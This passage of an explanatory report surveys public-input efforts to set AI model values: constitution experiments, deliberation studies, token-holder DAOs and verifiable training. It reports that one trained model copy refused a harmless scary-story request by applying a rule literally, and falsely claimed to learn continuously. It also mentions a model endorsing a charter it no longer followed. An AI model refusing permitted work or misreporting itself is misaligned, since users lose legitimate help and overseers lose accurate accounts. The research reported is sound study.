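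### What changed in the model

Anthropic trained two copies of a model in the same way, except that one used the public constitution and the other used Anthropic's own list of 58 principles. For each copy, a language model applied that copy's principles to pick the better of two answers to harmful prompts. Both copies learned helpfulness from the same human judgements, so the public's rules affected only part of the alignment data.

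About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on the needs of people with disabilities. It also more often described what the model should do, whereas Anthropic's mostly described what to avoid.

The two copies did about equally well on tests of capability. The public copy scored 72.3% on general knowledge and 85.6% on school mathematics, against 72.4% and 85.2% for the other. Human raters who talked to both found no significant difference in helpfulness and a barely significant one in harmlessness. The harmlessness gap was 22 points on a chess-style rating scale, so one copy would win about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues are inconsistent about which copy was less harmful. In their text they treat the result as a small advantage for Anthropic's constitution, but in their results table they label the same scores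 "harmfulness".

The clearest improvement was on social bias. The researchers used BBQ, a test whose questions leave out information needed to answer them, and measured how often each copy relied on a stereotype instead. The public copy was less biased on all nine dimensions tested, and the improvement on disability was particularly large. On political opinion, neither copy leaned further left or right than the other. The public copy's answers were two to three percentage points less similar to those of every political group, apparently because it declined to give an opinion more often. Declining more often might also explain some of the improvement on bias, since it is the safe response to a question with too little information. Because Anthropic trained only one model on each constitution, we don't know how much the scores would vary between training runs.

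Individual answers show how literally a model can take a rule. When a user requested a very scary story about death, the copy with Anthropic's constitution wrote one. The public copy refused, presumably because one of its principles favours the response that is "least scary". Another of its principles favours responses that indicate learning from mistakes. When a user asked whether the model could learn new things, the public copy claimed that it learned continuously and got smarter as it saw more data. The other copy correctly said that its knowledge came from its original training. The public copy did better on the moon landings, which it defended as real, while the other copy declined to take a view.

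The researchers wrote these prompts to bring out differences, so the answers don't show how often the copies would differ in ordinary use. The researchers also had no direct measure of how well either copy followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to design and evaluate constitutions, noted that researchers had still not investigated how closely such models follow individual principles.

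### Asking about cases instead of principles

Huang and colleagues suggest that participants might have given better guidance if they had seen examples of what a model does. Three other projects started from specific conversations or requests.

The smallest study, Google DeepMind's *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), went into the most depth. The researchers held eight online discussions with 44 Americans from groups that developers have tended to overlook. They recruited 12 people as women, nine as Latino, 11 as African American and 12 as Southeast Asian, and paid each $150. Experts on hate speech first listed themes that mattered to each group, and a language model produced hundreds of conversations on those themes. The researchers picked six to ten for each session, avoiding any that were obviously fine or extremely offensive. Participants rated the conversations, discussed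 them with a moderator for 90 minutes, and rated them again.

In one conversation, a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia asks about a PhD scholarship. The chatbot replies that they are probably eligible, then reverses its answer because they have worked in industry for five years. One participant thought it should have said it couldn't tell and referred the user to someone who could. Another worried that the reply could discourage people from applying when cost might already be a serious obstacle. Two of the researchers turned comments like these into 38 rules, and outside experts checked that the rules were faithful to what participants had said.

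The researchers then sorted their rules and those for three companies' models into categories. Impartiality made up 21% of STELA's entries and none of Claude's at the time, while human rights and deference to humanity made up 22% of Claude's and none of STELA's. Bergman and colleagues think this reflects a difference in priorities between developers and the communities. The choice of conversations may matter just as much, because people discussing how a chatbot stereotypes them have little reason to bring up threats to all of humanity. The researchers did not train a model on the 38 rules, so the rules' effect on behaviour is unknown.

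Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) argue in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* that the principles from Collective Constitutional AI are too vague to guide a model. Their criticism applies to some of the principles that were adopted, such as the ones favouring the response that is "most worthwhile" or "most acceptable". But they unfairly include "The AI should not give advice" among the statements on which the experiment found agreement. Huang and colleagues left that statement out because too few people supported it.

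Their alternative is a "moral graph", which they tested with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive requests, including one for advice about abortion. A chatbot asked each participant what they pay attention to when making such a choice, and summarised the answers on a "values card". In the dying mother's case, a card might list signs of how much she already suspects and openings for her to say what she wants to know. Participants then compared pairs of cards and judged whether one value was wiser than the other in that situation. Each such judgement adds a link to the graph from the less wise value to the wiser one. A developer would train the model to follow the values that most of the links lead to, though Klingefjord and colleagues left the training for future work.

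In the trial, 89% of participants felt the process represented them well, and 89% considered the final graph fair, even if other people had not judged their own value the wisest. Values from women who had sought advice about abortion often ranked near the top, although nobody had named these women as experts. This is an advantage over a simple vote, which gives the few people with experience of a problem no more weight than anyone else.

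The interviews also filter what people can contribute. If someone gives "Abortion is Murder" as a value, the chatbot asks about meaningful choices in their life until it reaches something more personal. Klingefjord and colleagues regard such statements as ideological slogans that obscure what people care about. But some participants may care about the conviction itself, and a card about helping a young woman find wise people to talk to would leave it out.

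OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the most international of these projects, which involved about 1,000 people who could read English in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. They didn't have to read the Model Spec. For each of five to 20 requests on sensitive subjects, participants ranked four possible answers and explained their rankings. OpenAI then had a language model rank the same answers according to the Spec. Its rankings matched theirs about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

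The 80% figure is weaker support for the Spec than it looks, because the ranking model had already learned from human preference data. Its rankings might have matched people's preferences even if the Spec had been quite different. OpenAI also acknowledges that its choice of requests shaped the feedback.

OpenAI tried using both a researcher and an automated system to turn the disagreements into amendments. The researcher noticed, for example, that participants would want a model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated system missed. But reading everything by hand would not be practical with many more participants. In both cases, OpenAI's internal reviewers decided what to adopt, and the company did not ask the participants whether the amendments matched what they had meant.

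### What the companies did with the answers

Anthropic's own account supports Peter and Devlin's report that it adopted only one principle from the public. *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), Anthropic's technical document for the models it released that March, describes one addition to the constitution, which tells Claude to be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them. Most of the other principles were the ones Anthropic had published in May 2023. Anthropic credits the addition with reducing stereotype bias. It did not explain why it left out the public's other distinctive principles, such as those about presenting all sides of an issue.

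The public has had more influence on OpenAI's Model Spec, though that influence is harder to trace. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) attributes some of the changes to outside feedback. At that point OpenAI was still running pilot studies with around 1,000 people to prepare for broader public input. In August it announced that the next release would include some of the changes from its survey. It had postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the feedback mechanisms the company is investing in. It is unclear how much of the public's contribution survived when OpenAI reorganised the whole document in October 2026.

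OpenAI also warned that it was less likely to accept changes to rules that rank higher in the Spec's order of authority. The public could therefore influence a model's default behaviour more easily than the limits that no user or developer can override. A shared decision would matter most for those limits, because people who dislike a default can often change it themselves.

### Is this participation-washing?

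Some researchers would consider much of this an empty gesture. Peter and Devlin cite a 2022 warning by Sloane and colleagues about "participation-washing", where a show of inclusion hides cheap or unpaid labour and gives communities no meaningful influence over the system. They also cite Young and colleagues (2024) on the limits of inclusion. Birhane and colleagues, whom Huang and colleagues cite, distinguish inclusion from participation. Someone whose writing ends up in a training set is included in the model but has no say in what it becomes. Peter and Devlin place Collective Constitutional AI and STELA at the consultative end of the scale, because participants gave their views but could not determine how the finished model would behave.

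The charge about influence is partly fair to level at Anthropic, which promised participants on its web page that they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab". They did write most of the rules for an experimental model, but only one of their principles went into Claude, and anyone who read that promise could reasonably have expected more. The charge about labour is harder to assess. STELA paid its participants $75 an hour, but Peter and Devlin point out that Huang and colleagues give little information about working conditions.

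Defenders of these projects reply that consultation can inform a company without binding it. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), a policy memo about the experiment, argues that public input can reveal blind spots in a model's design. For example, the disability principle gave the public's constitution a specific focus on accessibility that Anthropic's lacked, and the company changed its models as a result. Anthropic and OpenAI also published their participants' contributions, so other people can use the data.

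In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026) argues that the public should set values and priorities and experts should work out how to meet them. Rose, who works at IBM and previously worked at Meta, concedes that many early consultations on AI were easy to keep separate from the decisions that mattered. To show that listening to the public helps, Rose cites Taiwan, where public trust rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020 as the government introduced digital consultation and changed how it communicated. The Taiwanese example does little to support surveys run by companies. A different party came to power in 2016, which could account for some of the change. Taiwanese voters can also remove a government that ignores them, whereas people who answer an AI company's survey have no such power over the company.

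Still, developers have good reasons to keep a veto. OpenAI's participants judged one conversation at a time. A persuasive political message may seem harmless in a single chat, but it is more worrying if a campaign can have the same chat with millions of voters. Bergman and colleagues found tensions between what their participants wanted and what experts on law and human rights advised. A harmless-sounding rule can also have silly results, such as the refusal to write a scary story.

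A company could keep its veto and still make the exercise meaningful by promising beforehand to respond publicly to every proposal that wins broad support. Participants would then know which of their ideas the company had rejected and why. OpenAI came closer to this than Anthropic did, because it described both the changes it adopted and those it rejected. But OpenAI alone still decided whether its reasons were good enough.

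### A council that could bind

*Democratic AI is Possible. The Democracy Levels* (2024) points out that people in the field often use "democratization" to mean only that AI is open and accessible. Neither open access nor consultation takes the final decision away from the company. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (2026), Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, proposes a People's AI Constitution Council, which would come closer to doing so.

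The council would consist of 100 Americans chosen by lot, serving for two years after a three-month course on AI. They would select three constitutions from submissions by AI companies, non-profits and universities, and from public submissions that had attracted 100,000 signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, would analyse the submissions for gaps and risks and test how models trained on them performed. If AI advanced so far that a chosen constitution became inadequate, CAISI could reconvene the council to amend it. Otherwise the three would stand until the next council kept, changed or replaced them.

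A company that wanted to sell AI to the federal government would have to train its models on one of the three. It could refuse and give up the contracts, or sell to the government and still offer other customers models trained differently. Frazier expects few companies to turn down federal business and many private customers to come to prefer models that meet the same standard. Rose mentions the council as a possible way to move from public input to public oversight.

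A council of 100 people chosen by lot doesn't depend on turnout. Facebook, now Meta, let its users vote on some of its policies but gave up after too few took part. The council would also have time to study the subject, unlike the participants in Collective Constitutional AI, most of whom cast a few dozen quick votes.

Frazier offers the plan as a sketch and expects it to have flaws. One is that the council would select constitutions but not draft them. AI companies have the staff to write polished submissions, so all three winners could be company documents, and each company could then adopt the one closest to what it already did. Government and industry experts would prepare the course for members, and CAISI would vet it. Whoever controls the course and the shortlist would hold much of the power meant for the council.

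A hundred people is also a small sample. If a group makes up 1% of the population, about 37% of randomly drawn councils would have no member from it. Quotas could guarantee seats for some groups, though not for every group with a distinctive interest in how AI behaves. People with young children or insecure jobs might be more likely to refuse a two-year appointment, which would make the council less representative than the group first drawn by lottery.

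Members might also fail to agree, however well informed they were. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* says that deliberation attracts AI engineers because it seems to offer the best understanding of the public good. Frazier's council would approve three constitutions, which leaves some room for members who want different things.

Enforcement would be the hardest part. A contract can require a company to train its model on a constitution, but that doesn't guarantee the model will follow it. A government buyer couldn't find this out by questioning the model either, since the model that Baines and colleagues retrained kept endorsing a charter it had largely stopped following. CAISI would need to test what models do in realistic situations, including ones the company had not prepared for, and repeat the tests whenever a company updated its model.

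The council would also need a legal basis. Frazier thinks Congress is badly suited to setting the values of AI models, partly because so many Americans distrust it. Yet Congress would probably have to create the council and make federal contracts depend on its choices. A president might be able to do some of this by executive order, but the next president could cancel the order. CAISI, which advises the council, is part of the executive branch, so an administration that disliked the council's choices could put pressure on CAISI.

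Finally, only Americans would serve on the council, although people all over the world use the models. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* suggests that the heads of AI companies may be better placed than elected leaders to organise a global deliberation. It concedes that a document from an unrepresentative part of humanity would have limited legitimacy, but points out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations corrected this. However, those constitutions had legal force, so the people they excluded had something to gain by fighting for inclusion, whereas a company that organised a global deliberation could ignore the result.

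## Can holders of a crypto token govern a model's values?

A company that consults the public can ignore the answer. Some people hope to prevent this with a DAO (decentralised autonomous organisation), a group that runs its rules and votes through programs, called smart contracts, on a blockchain. A blockchain is a shared record kept by many computers, so no single computer can alter it. Smart contracts can carry out the result of a vote automatically, so if members vote to pay a contributor, the money can move without a treasurer's approval. Members usually vote with crypto tokens, which anyone can buy.

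*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the blockchain research group IC3, considers whether DAOs could govern AI as well as money. It suggests that communities are better placed to choose a model's values and fine-tuning data than its technical design. If a vote on those values took effect automatically, as a vote on a payment does, the developer could not veto it.

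### From proposal to execution

Arbitrum's DAO governs blockchain networks built on top of Ethereum, a larger blockchain, and its token is called ARB. Arbitrum Foundation's *The lifecycle and anatomy of an Arbitrum Improvement Proposal (AIP)* sets out what happens when a member wants to change the DAO's constitution. The member should first post the idea on a forum for a week's discussion and then hold a week-long poll, though neither step is required. To make a formal proposal, the member must control at least 1 million ARB worth of votes, including any lent by other holders. Three days later, the system records how many votes everyone has, and a vote lasting at least 14 days begins.

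To pass, the proposal needs more votes for than against and must reach a quorum, or minimum level of participation. People who dislike the result then have eight days to withdraw their money. Sending the decision to Ethereum takes at least another week, and unfinished transactions then have three days to settle before the smart contracts make the change. The whole process takes at least 42 days from the start of the poll.

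Other DAOs automate less. Voting directly on a blockchain can be expensive, so many DAOs vote on a website such as Snapshot and record only the result on the blockchain (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025, *Slaying the Dragon*). The people in charge may then fail to honour the vote. Many DAOs also have a security council, a few trusted people who can overturn a vote if they suspect fraud.

### Ways of counting votes

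Each crypto token usually counts as one vote. Suppose one person holds 10,000 tokens and wants a model to be blunt with users, while 400 people hold nine each and want it to be gentle. The 400 people lose, 3,600 votes to 10,000.

Quadratic voting reduces the advantage of large holders by giving each person votes equal to the square root of the tokens they commit. If one holder commits 10,000 tokens and 400 others commit nine each, the small holders win by 1,200 votes to 100. But the large holder can divide the 10,000 tokens evenly among *n* accounts. Each account then has √(10,000/*n*) votes, and together they have 100√*n*. With 144 accounts the vote is tied, and with more the large holder wins.

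| Counting rule | One holder of 10,000 | 400 holders of nine each |
|---|---|---|
| By holdings | 10,000 | 3,600 |
| Square root, one account each | 100 | 1,200 |
| Square root, large holder using 145 accounts | 1,204 | 1,200 |

In a Sybil attack, one person poses as many to gain influence. This is easy on a blockchain because anyone can open accounts without giving a name, so quadratic voting needs some way to check identity. Voting by holdings doesn't have this weakness. Splitting a large holding among 145 small accounts adds no votes, because the rich holder already gets full weight for every token.

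Conviction voting gives more weight to people who have supported an option for longer. In a common version, a holder's weight each day is a fixed fraction of the previous day's weight, plus the number of crypto tokens they have committed to the option. If the fraction is 0.9, someone who commits 100 tokens has a weight of 100 on the first day, 190 on the second and 271 on the third, and their weight approaches 1,000. This makes it harder to sway a decision by buying a large stake just before it. It also makes the group slow to change course, which would be a problem if a model had started giving dangerous advice. And a large holder who waits as long as everyone else still has more weight than smaller holders.

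Holders can also delegate their votes to someone who follows the issues more closely. Delegation raises participation, but Allen and colleagues warn that it can create very powerful delegates. It can also hurt small holders under quadratic voting. If the 400 small holders all delegate to one person and the system takes the square root of their combined holdings, their 3,600 crypto tokens give them only 60 votes, and they lose to the large holder's 100.

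### An experiment with voting rules

Sharma, Kwon and colleagues, in *Inclusive.AI*, tested how such rules work when people decide what an AI model should do. Their 183 participants were people with disabilities, particularly visual impairments, and people from Global South countries such as Bangladesh, India and Pakistan. Developers often overlook both groups. These participants knew AI well; about 80% used tools such as ChatGPT at least weekly, and 73% had a university degree.

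The participants started with a picture that DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, had made from the request "A nurse is helping a CEO". They discussed whether they would want the picture to look different, first with a chatbot and then with one another online. Many accepted some stereotypes. One pointed out that 86% of nurses are women, so it made sense for the nurse to be a woman. Others wanted the model to produce several pictures to choose from. Some people in the Global South thought the nurse and the CEO were standing improperly close together, a concern the Americans didn't raise.

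Participants then voted on how to update the model. They could keep it as it was, have it use more information about the user, have it track and apply the user's preferences, or add tags to requests. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups of 44 to 47 people. Two groups used quadratic voting, and the other two used a weighted ranking in which people spread their crypto tokens across the options. Under each method, members of one group received equal numbers of crypto tokens, while in the other a fifth of the members received 80% of them, as if they had been early adopters.

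The researchers' table of average allocations covers 102 of the participants. It shows what share of their crypto tokens people gave to each option.

| Group | Keep the model | Use information about the user | Track preferences | Add tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, equal holdings | 16% | 16% | 32% | 26% |
| Quadratic, 20/80 holdings | 9% | 15% | 34% | 26% |
| Ranked, equal holdings | 15% | 25% | 32% | 21% |
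| Ranked, 20/80 holdings | 11% | 28% | 30% | 23% |

Sharma and colleagues write in their abstract that different voting arrangements led to different winners, but in these averages, tracking preferences came first in all four groups. The averages count each person equally, so a few large holders could still have changed the winner in the 20/80 groups. The voting method most clearly affected the second option, whose share was about 11 percentage points lower under quadratic voting (p = 0.02). That effect was no longer significant once the researchers included an interaction between the voting method and the distribution of holdings.

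The distribution of holdings had no significant effect on these shares either. This doesn't show that inequality is harmless, because someone with 1,000 crypto tokens may divide them in the same proportions as someone with ten, and the difference in their power appears only when the tokens are added up. Among blind participants, unequal holdings seemed to matter under the ranked method, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.08).

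Participants rated quadratic voting as fairer than ranking, by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. They rated quadratic voting with equal holdings as the most democratic combination. Quadratic voting scored lower on some measures, such as civil liberties. The survey had 23 measures of how people saw the process, so we would expect about one to look significant by chance.

The favourite option, in which the model learns each user's preferences, also avoids a collective decision. The group no longer has to agree on what a nurse should look like. That works for pictures, but it wouldn't settle questions such as whether a model should help one user deceive another.

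The experiment did not oblige OpenAI to change DALL-E, and one participant wrote, "I am skeptical though that developers will do the right thing". *Aligning AI with Public Values* (Sharma, Potter and colleagues, 2025) describes a follow-up in which 114 Americans voted on how a model should describe a clip from a 2020 presidential debate. Giving more specific facts received the largest average share in every group. Its lead was smallest under quadratic voting with 20/80 holdings, at 33% against 31% for analysing the speakers' emotions. The same doubt about developers came up in the follow-up, and the researchers concluded that government guidelines and audits might be needed to make them comply.

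### What holders of crypto tokens have governed so far

The AI Protocol Institute governs a set of smart contracts that people use to create and trade AI characters. In December 2022 it asked holders of its crypto token, ALI, to vote on a constitution whose preamble begins "We, the People". The institute's *Inaugural Vote for the Constitution of the AI Protocol* lists 17 voters, who cast a total of 4.1 million ALI.

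The constitution makes everyone who holds ALI a member until they sell it. It condemns harassment and the sexual exploitation of children, and lets the institute suspend or ban people who break these rules. In a crisis, decisions must serve the greatest number of members. People who only talk to the characters are not members, so they have no vote, and the crisis rule does not mention their interests. The constitution covers what people may make with the institute's technology, but not how to train the models behind the characters, so someone could obey every article and still build a character on a model whose values are quite different from the constitution's.

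Bittensor is a much larger project. It pays people in its crypto token, TAO, to do AI work, including training models, and divides this work among networks called subnets. Allen and colleagues describe Bittensor as using votes weighted by holdings to govern its subnets. But Bittensor's *Governance*, part of the project's documentation, says of the network as a whole, "There is no on-chain voting today." An earlier system in which the largest stakeholders voted no longer exists. Three keys belonging to the Opentensor Foundation control upgrades and other privileged operations.

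Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026) describes a replacement, which had not launched by mid-2026. A selected group of up to 20 people could make proposals, and two of the three keyholders would have to approve each one. At most 32 reviewers would then have one or two days to object. Sixteen seats would go to the accounts with the largest stakes and 16 to the owners of the subnets with the highest market prices. A proposal would take effect unless at least 51% of the reviewers voted against it. This would check the three keyholders' power, but ordinary TAO holders would still have no direct vote.

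Control of the network has already caused a public dispute. Covenant AI had trained a 72-billion-parameter model on Bittensor, using volunteers' computers connected over the internet, and many people took this as evidence that decentralised training could work. Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, then left Bittensor, accusing it of "decentralisation theatre" and its co-founder Jacob Steeves of exercising far more control than the public believed. Covenant alleged that its subnets had lost their payments and that it had lost its moderation rights. BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* reported that TAO fell by about 18% and that nobody had independently confirmed the allegations. The three-key arrangement shows that the network is more centralised than its reputation suggests, but it doesn't prove Covenant's allegations.

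Bittensor's investors can influence which models people train even without a vote. Since July, the network has divided new payments among subnets in proportion to their average market price (Arbos, 2026, *The V431 Upgrade*), so buying into a subnet can bring it more money for training. The same release introduced a form of conviction, under which people can contest ownership of a subnet by committing to it over time. Both changes give investors more influence over subnets, but investors will mostly support what they expect to be profitable. A subnet training a model to give careful advice to grieving families would have to compete for money with one training a model to trade shares.

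The companies Modulus Labs and Giza are exploring DAOs for networks that verify the output of AI models. Allen and colleagues found that governance there similarly covers technical settings but not the models themselves. They conclude from their survey that community governance of alignment "has been explored but not put into practice".

### Burning money to gain influence

One proposal would connect payment and training more directly. Anyone could write down how they want AI to behave and store this wish on a blockchain for a small fee. They could give the wish more weight by permanently destroying ("burning") money. During training, a language model would score each answer from the model being trained against a sample of the wishes. It would average the scores, weighting each by the amount burned for that wish, and training would favour answers with a high average.

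The hope is that selfishness will cancel out. Suppose each wish has one part that benefits humanity and another that benefits whoever makes it. If one company wants AI to promote its products and a rival wants the opposite, the selfish parts of their wishes oppose each other, while the parts that benefit everyone add up. People would also have a reason not to spend money on a wish that others will pay to oppose.

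This works only if no one pays much more than everyone else. If one person burns $10,000 and 1,000 people burn $1 each, the one person has 91% of the weight. Even if the other 1,000 people agree completely, their combined 9% can't cancel that person's selfish part. Square-root weights would give the large payer 100 against the others' 1,000, but that person could regain the majority by splitting the money among more than 100 accounts.

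The proposal's defence of letting influence depend on wealth is that rich people already influence AI in less visible ways. The wishes would be public, so anyone could see that one of them carried 91% of the weight, but their authors would be anonymous. Anonymity would protect someone who disagrees with their government or employer, but also a company or government that secretly paid for a wish.

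The scoring method also largely undoes the proposal's promise to keep people's wishes separate instead of averaging their opinions, because it averages the scores. In the case of the dying mother, if half the weight favours telling her the truth at once and half favours protecting her from it, a vague answer that partly satisfies both sides could score better than either answer people wanted.

### Low turnout and bought votes

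Allen and colleagues warn that DAOs for AI would inherit the problems of existing ones: people can buy votes, few members take part, and power tends to concentrate among those who are already rich or prominent. Balietti and colleagues compile studies of how serious these problems are. In one, average participation was 6.3%, compared with 70% to 80% in traditional corporations. In another, participation had fallen to between 1% and 2% of eligible voters in the latest votes examined. Across 342 DAOs, voters who each had more than 5% of the votes cast on a proposal controlled 76.2% of the voting power.

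Low turnout makes a takeover cheaper because the attacker only needs to outvote the people who show up. In 2024 a trader known as Humpy built up a large stake in Compound, a lending system, and won a vote to move some of its money to a vault under Humpy's control. The money stayed where it was only because the two sides settled days later and cancelled the proposal. Researchers have also found voters who held crypto tokens only while a single proposal was being decided. A political campaign could likewise buy crypto tokens before a vote on how a model discusses elections, then sell them afterwards and perhaps get back most of what it spent.

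Open voting also makes bribery easier, since a briber can check how the bribed person voted. Partly for this reason, some DAOs have begun to offer secret ballots. Allen and colleagues caution that simply adapting an existing secret-ballot system to votes weighted by holdings can expose how people voted. For example, a very large holder's vote could change the total by a recognisable amount.

Supporters of DAOs argue that holders have a financial reason to vote well, because bad decisions lower the value of their tokens. This makes some sense for a lending system, but the people harmed by a decision about a model's values may hold no tokens. The mother in the earlier example doesn't even use the model. Holders may also profit from harm, for example if a chatbot that encourages lonely people to keep talking earns more than one that suggests calling a friend. Balietti and colleagues describe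 a worse possibility, in which a trader bets that the token's price will fall and then votes for a damaging decision.

Giving each person the same number of crypto tokens for free would remove the initial advantage of wealth. But if people can sell their tokens, ownership may still become concentrated, and if they can't, the system is close to an ordinary vote.

### Why a developer can ignore the result

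When Arbitrum's members approve a software change, smart contracts install it. But a large language model is far too big to train on a blockchain, because every computer in the network would have to repeat the calculations. The developer trains it in a data centre instead, where a smart contract cannot change it. Allen and colleagues conclude that without mature methods for verifying training, governance decisions "lack teeth".

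A vote on values also leaves more to interpretation than a vote on software. Arbitrum's members can approve the exact code that will run. If holders of a crypto token vote that a model should respect a patient's wishes, someone still has to turn this into examples, stories or instructions for grading answers. That person can narrow or weaken the rule. Holders could limit this by voting on the finished alignment data, though few of them would read thousands of examples.

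Allen and colleagues suggest enforcing votes with a financial deposit. A developer would lock the deposit in a smart contract and lose it, a penalty called slashing, if it failed to prove that it had trained the model as the vote required. The deposit would have to be worth more than the developer could gain by disobeying. For a leading AI company, that could be an enormous sum, which it would have little reason to volunteer. Proving how the model was trained is an even harder problem.

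### What verifiable training would have to prove

The proof would have to start with the developer publishing a hash of the alignment data that holders had approved. A hash is a short code calculated from the whole file. Changing even one word produces a different hash, so the developer could not later swap the file unnoticed. The developer would then have to prove that it trained on this file and on nothing else that could cancel its effect. Proving only that the approved data was included would be almost worthless, because a few contrary examples can undo most of the effect of midtraining, as the experiment with AI clerks showed.

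Next, the developer would have to show that it started from the agreed model and followed the agreed training procedure. Allen and colleagues describe three ways to prove that a computer did a calculation correctly. One is to run the calculation inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that signs a statement of which program ran on which data. This is efficient and can keep the data secret, but everyone has to trust the hardware and its operator. Another is to produce a cryptographic proof that takes far less work to check than the original calculation, but doing this for the training of a leading model is well beyond current methods.

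The remaining approach is to accept the developer's result unless somebody challenges it. The developer and the challenger each record a hash of the computer's memory after every step. If their final results differ, they compare their hashes at the halfway point. If those match, the disputed step is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. They keep halving the disputed section until one step remains, which a referee can check. A calculation with a million steps takes about 20 rounds.

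AI training makes this harder because computers round off numbers. Two machines that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different answers, so a difference does not prove that anyone cheated. A system called TAO (unrelated to Bittensor's crypto token) allows for small differences within calculated limits. Another, Verde, can settle disputes about training, but its referees have to do calculations too large for a smart contract. Few members of the public have the data and computing power that a challenger would also need to repeat at least part of the training.

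Finally, users would need evidence that the model answering them is the one in the proof. A company could train a model as the voters wished and then give the public a different one, or add hidden instructions that change its behaviour. Trusted hardware could help by signing each answer together with the hash of the model that produced it. All of this would show only that the developer followed the agreed procedure, so voters would still have to test whether the model behaves as they hoped.

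A simpler arrangement might avoid some of these steps. A developer could train several candidate models, let outsiders test them, and ask token holders to vote for one, identified by its hash. Holders would then judge behaviour they could observe, and the developer would not have to prove how it trained the winner. It would still have to prove that it was using the winner, and it would keep considerable power by choosing the candidates.

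### Keeping a public record of changes

The best argument for using a blockchain is that it can keep a record of a model's rules that nobody can secretly change. This has little to do with voting. Allen and colleagues suggest recording which principles a developer used to align a model and how they changed over time, so that auditors and the public can check them.

Arbitrum provides an example of such a record. In February 2026 a member proposed a new quorum, which the DAO has since put into effect. ArbitrumDAO's *DVP Quorum & Proposal Cancellation* (2026) includes the old and new wording of the constitution, gives the reasons for each number and links to an outside security audit. The smart contracts store a hash of the constitution, so anyone can check whether a copy is the current version.

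Constitutional changes used to require votes from 4.5% of all eligible ARB, but now require half of the ARB that owners have delegated for voting, with a minimum of 150 million and a maximum of 450 million. When the member made the proposal, owners had delegated about 349 million ARB, so the quorum would fall from roughly 218 million to 174 million, or about 3.6% of the eligible total. The DAO needed the change partly because the old quorum had at times been very hard to reach. The record is excellent, but it also shows how few holders take part. A group with 3.6% of the eligible ARB can now amend the constitution if fewer votes are cast against the change.

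The waiting period may be the more useful feature to copy. Arbitrum gives people who oppose a change eight days to withdraw their money before the change starts to take effect. Similar notice from an AI company would let a hospital that uses its model test the new version on questions from patients' families, and switch to another supplier if the answers got worse. Emergency changes would have to be exempt, since a company shouldn't have to wait 42 days to stop its model from explaining how to make a weapon.

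A company could do all of this without selling votes. Anthropic or OpenAI could put a hash of each version of its constitution on a public blockchain, publish the old and new wording with reasons for the change, and commit to a notice period. The company would still write the rules, and outsiders could not tell from the record whether it had trained the model on them. But they could prove what the company had promised on any given date, even if it later removed the document from its website.

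## Should each community tune its own model instead?

A community that trains its own model doesn't need an AI company to accept its stories, rules or votes. Thinking Machines argues for this approach in its July 2026 essay, starting from knowledge rather than values.

A chef or a shopkeeper knows many things that are unwritten, keep changing, and would be of little use to another business. Thinking Machines cites the economist Friedrich Hayek for the view that central planners fail because they can't gather such knowledge, however clever they are. The company argues that in most work, people have to keep shaping the model where they use it. It makes exceptions for chess and mathematics, where the goal is fixed and nothing relevant is hidden, so an AI system can advance quickly on its own.

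Values are just as local in this account. AI companies use each flagship model to generate training data for the next model and to grade it, so successive models share a single character, and every user gets it. Writing your values into a prompt doesn't help enough, because it changes the model's surface behaviour but not its deeper habits. If prompts could change its core behaviour, attackers would use them for that too. The proposed solution is therefore for owners to train their values into the model's parameters. The essay offers no measurements to support this last step, although the company's business depends on it.

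### What Thinking Machines sells

The business is Tinker, a service for fine-tuning open-weight models, which opened to its first users in October 2025. Thinking Machines runs the computers, while customers choose the data and the training method. In July 2026 the company added its own model, Inkling, which anyone can download. It has 975 billion parameters and uses 41 billion of them for each token. Thinking Machines presents it as a good model to customise, not as the strongest available. As a demonstration, Inkling wrote and ran a training job that taught it to avoid the letter e, which took about 27 minutes. Values are harder to train this way because no two-line program can check whether an answer treats a dying woman with respect, as one can check for the letter e.

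*Murati's Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that Thinking Machines doesn't aim to make money from Inkling itself. Its revenue comes from Tinker, whose customers include the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates. Firms are more likely than communities to be able to pay for Tinker.

A community that downloads Inkling can keep it for good, but Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) points out that Thinking Machines' later models may not be open. The company's *Free Research API Tier Terms of Service* already covers proprietary models that users may not fine-tune or download.

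The community also inherits other people's choices. Thinking Machines trained Inkling to follow an internal specification of safe behaviour. It began the later training with text generated by other open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. This was a small part of the training, but an odd one, because Thinking Machines criticises its rivals for training each model on the outputs of an earlier one. In the statement quoted by Willison, the company says little about the rest of the data except that it includes public content from the internet and datasets from third parties, so a community can't tell from the statement what it is building on.

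### How an adapter works

Tinker trains LoRA adapters, because retraining every parameter of a large model for each customer would cost too much. A model stores most of its parameters in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. At each step it multiplies a list of numbers *x*, representing the text so far, by a matrix *W*. An adapter leaves *W* alone and adds the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, so the output changes from *Wx* to

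*Wx* + *BAx*.

Suppose *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. With an adapter of rank 16, *A* has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and *B* has 4,096 rows and 16 columns. Together they hold 131,072 numbers, 1/128 as many as *W*, and training adjusts only these. *A* reduces the input to 16 numbers, and *B* turns those into a correction to the output.

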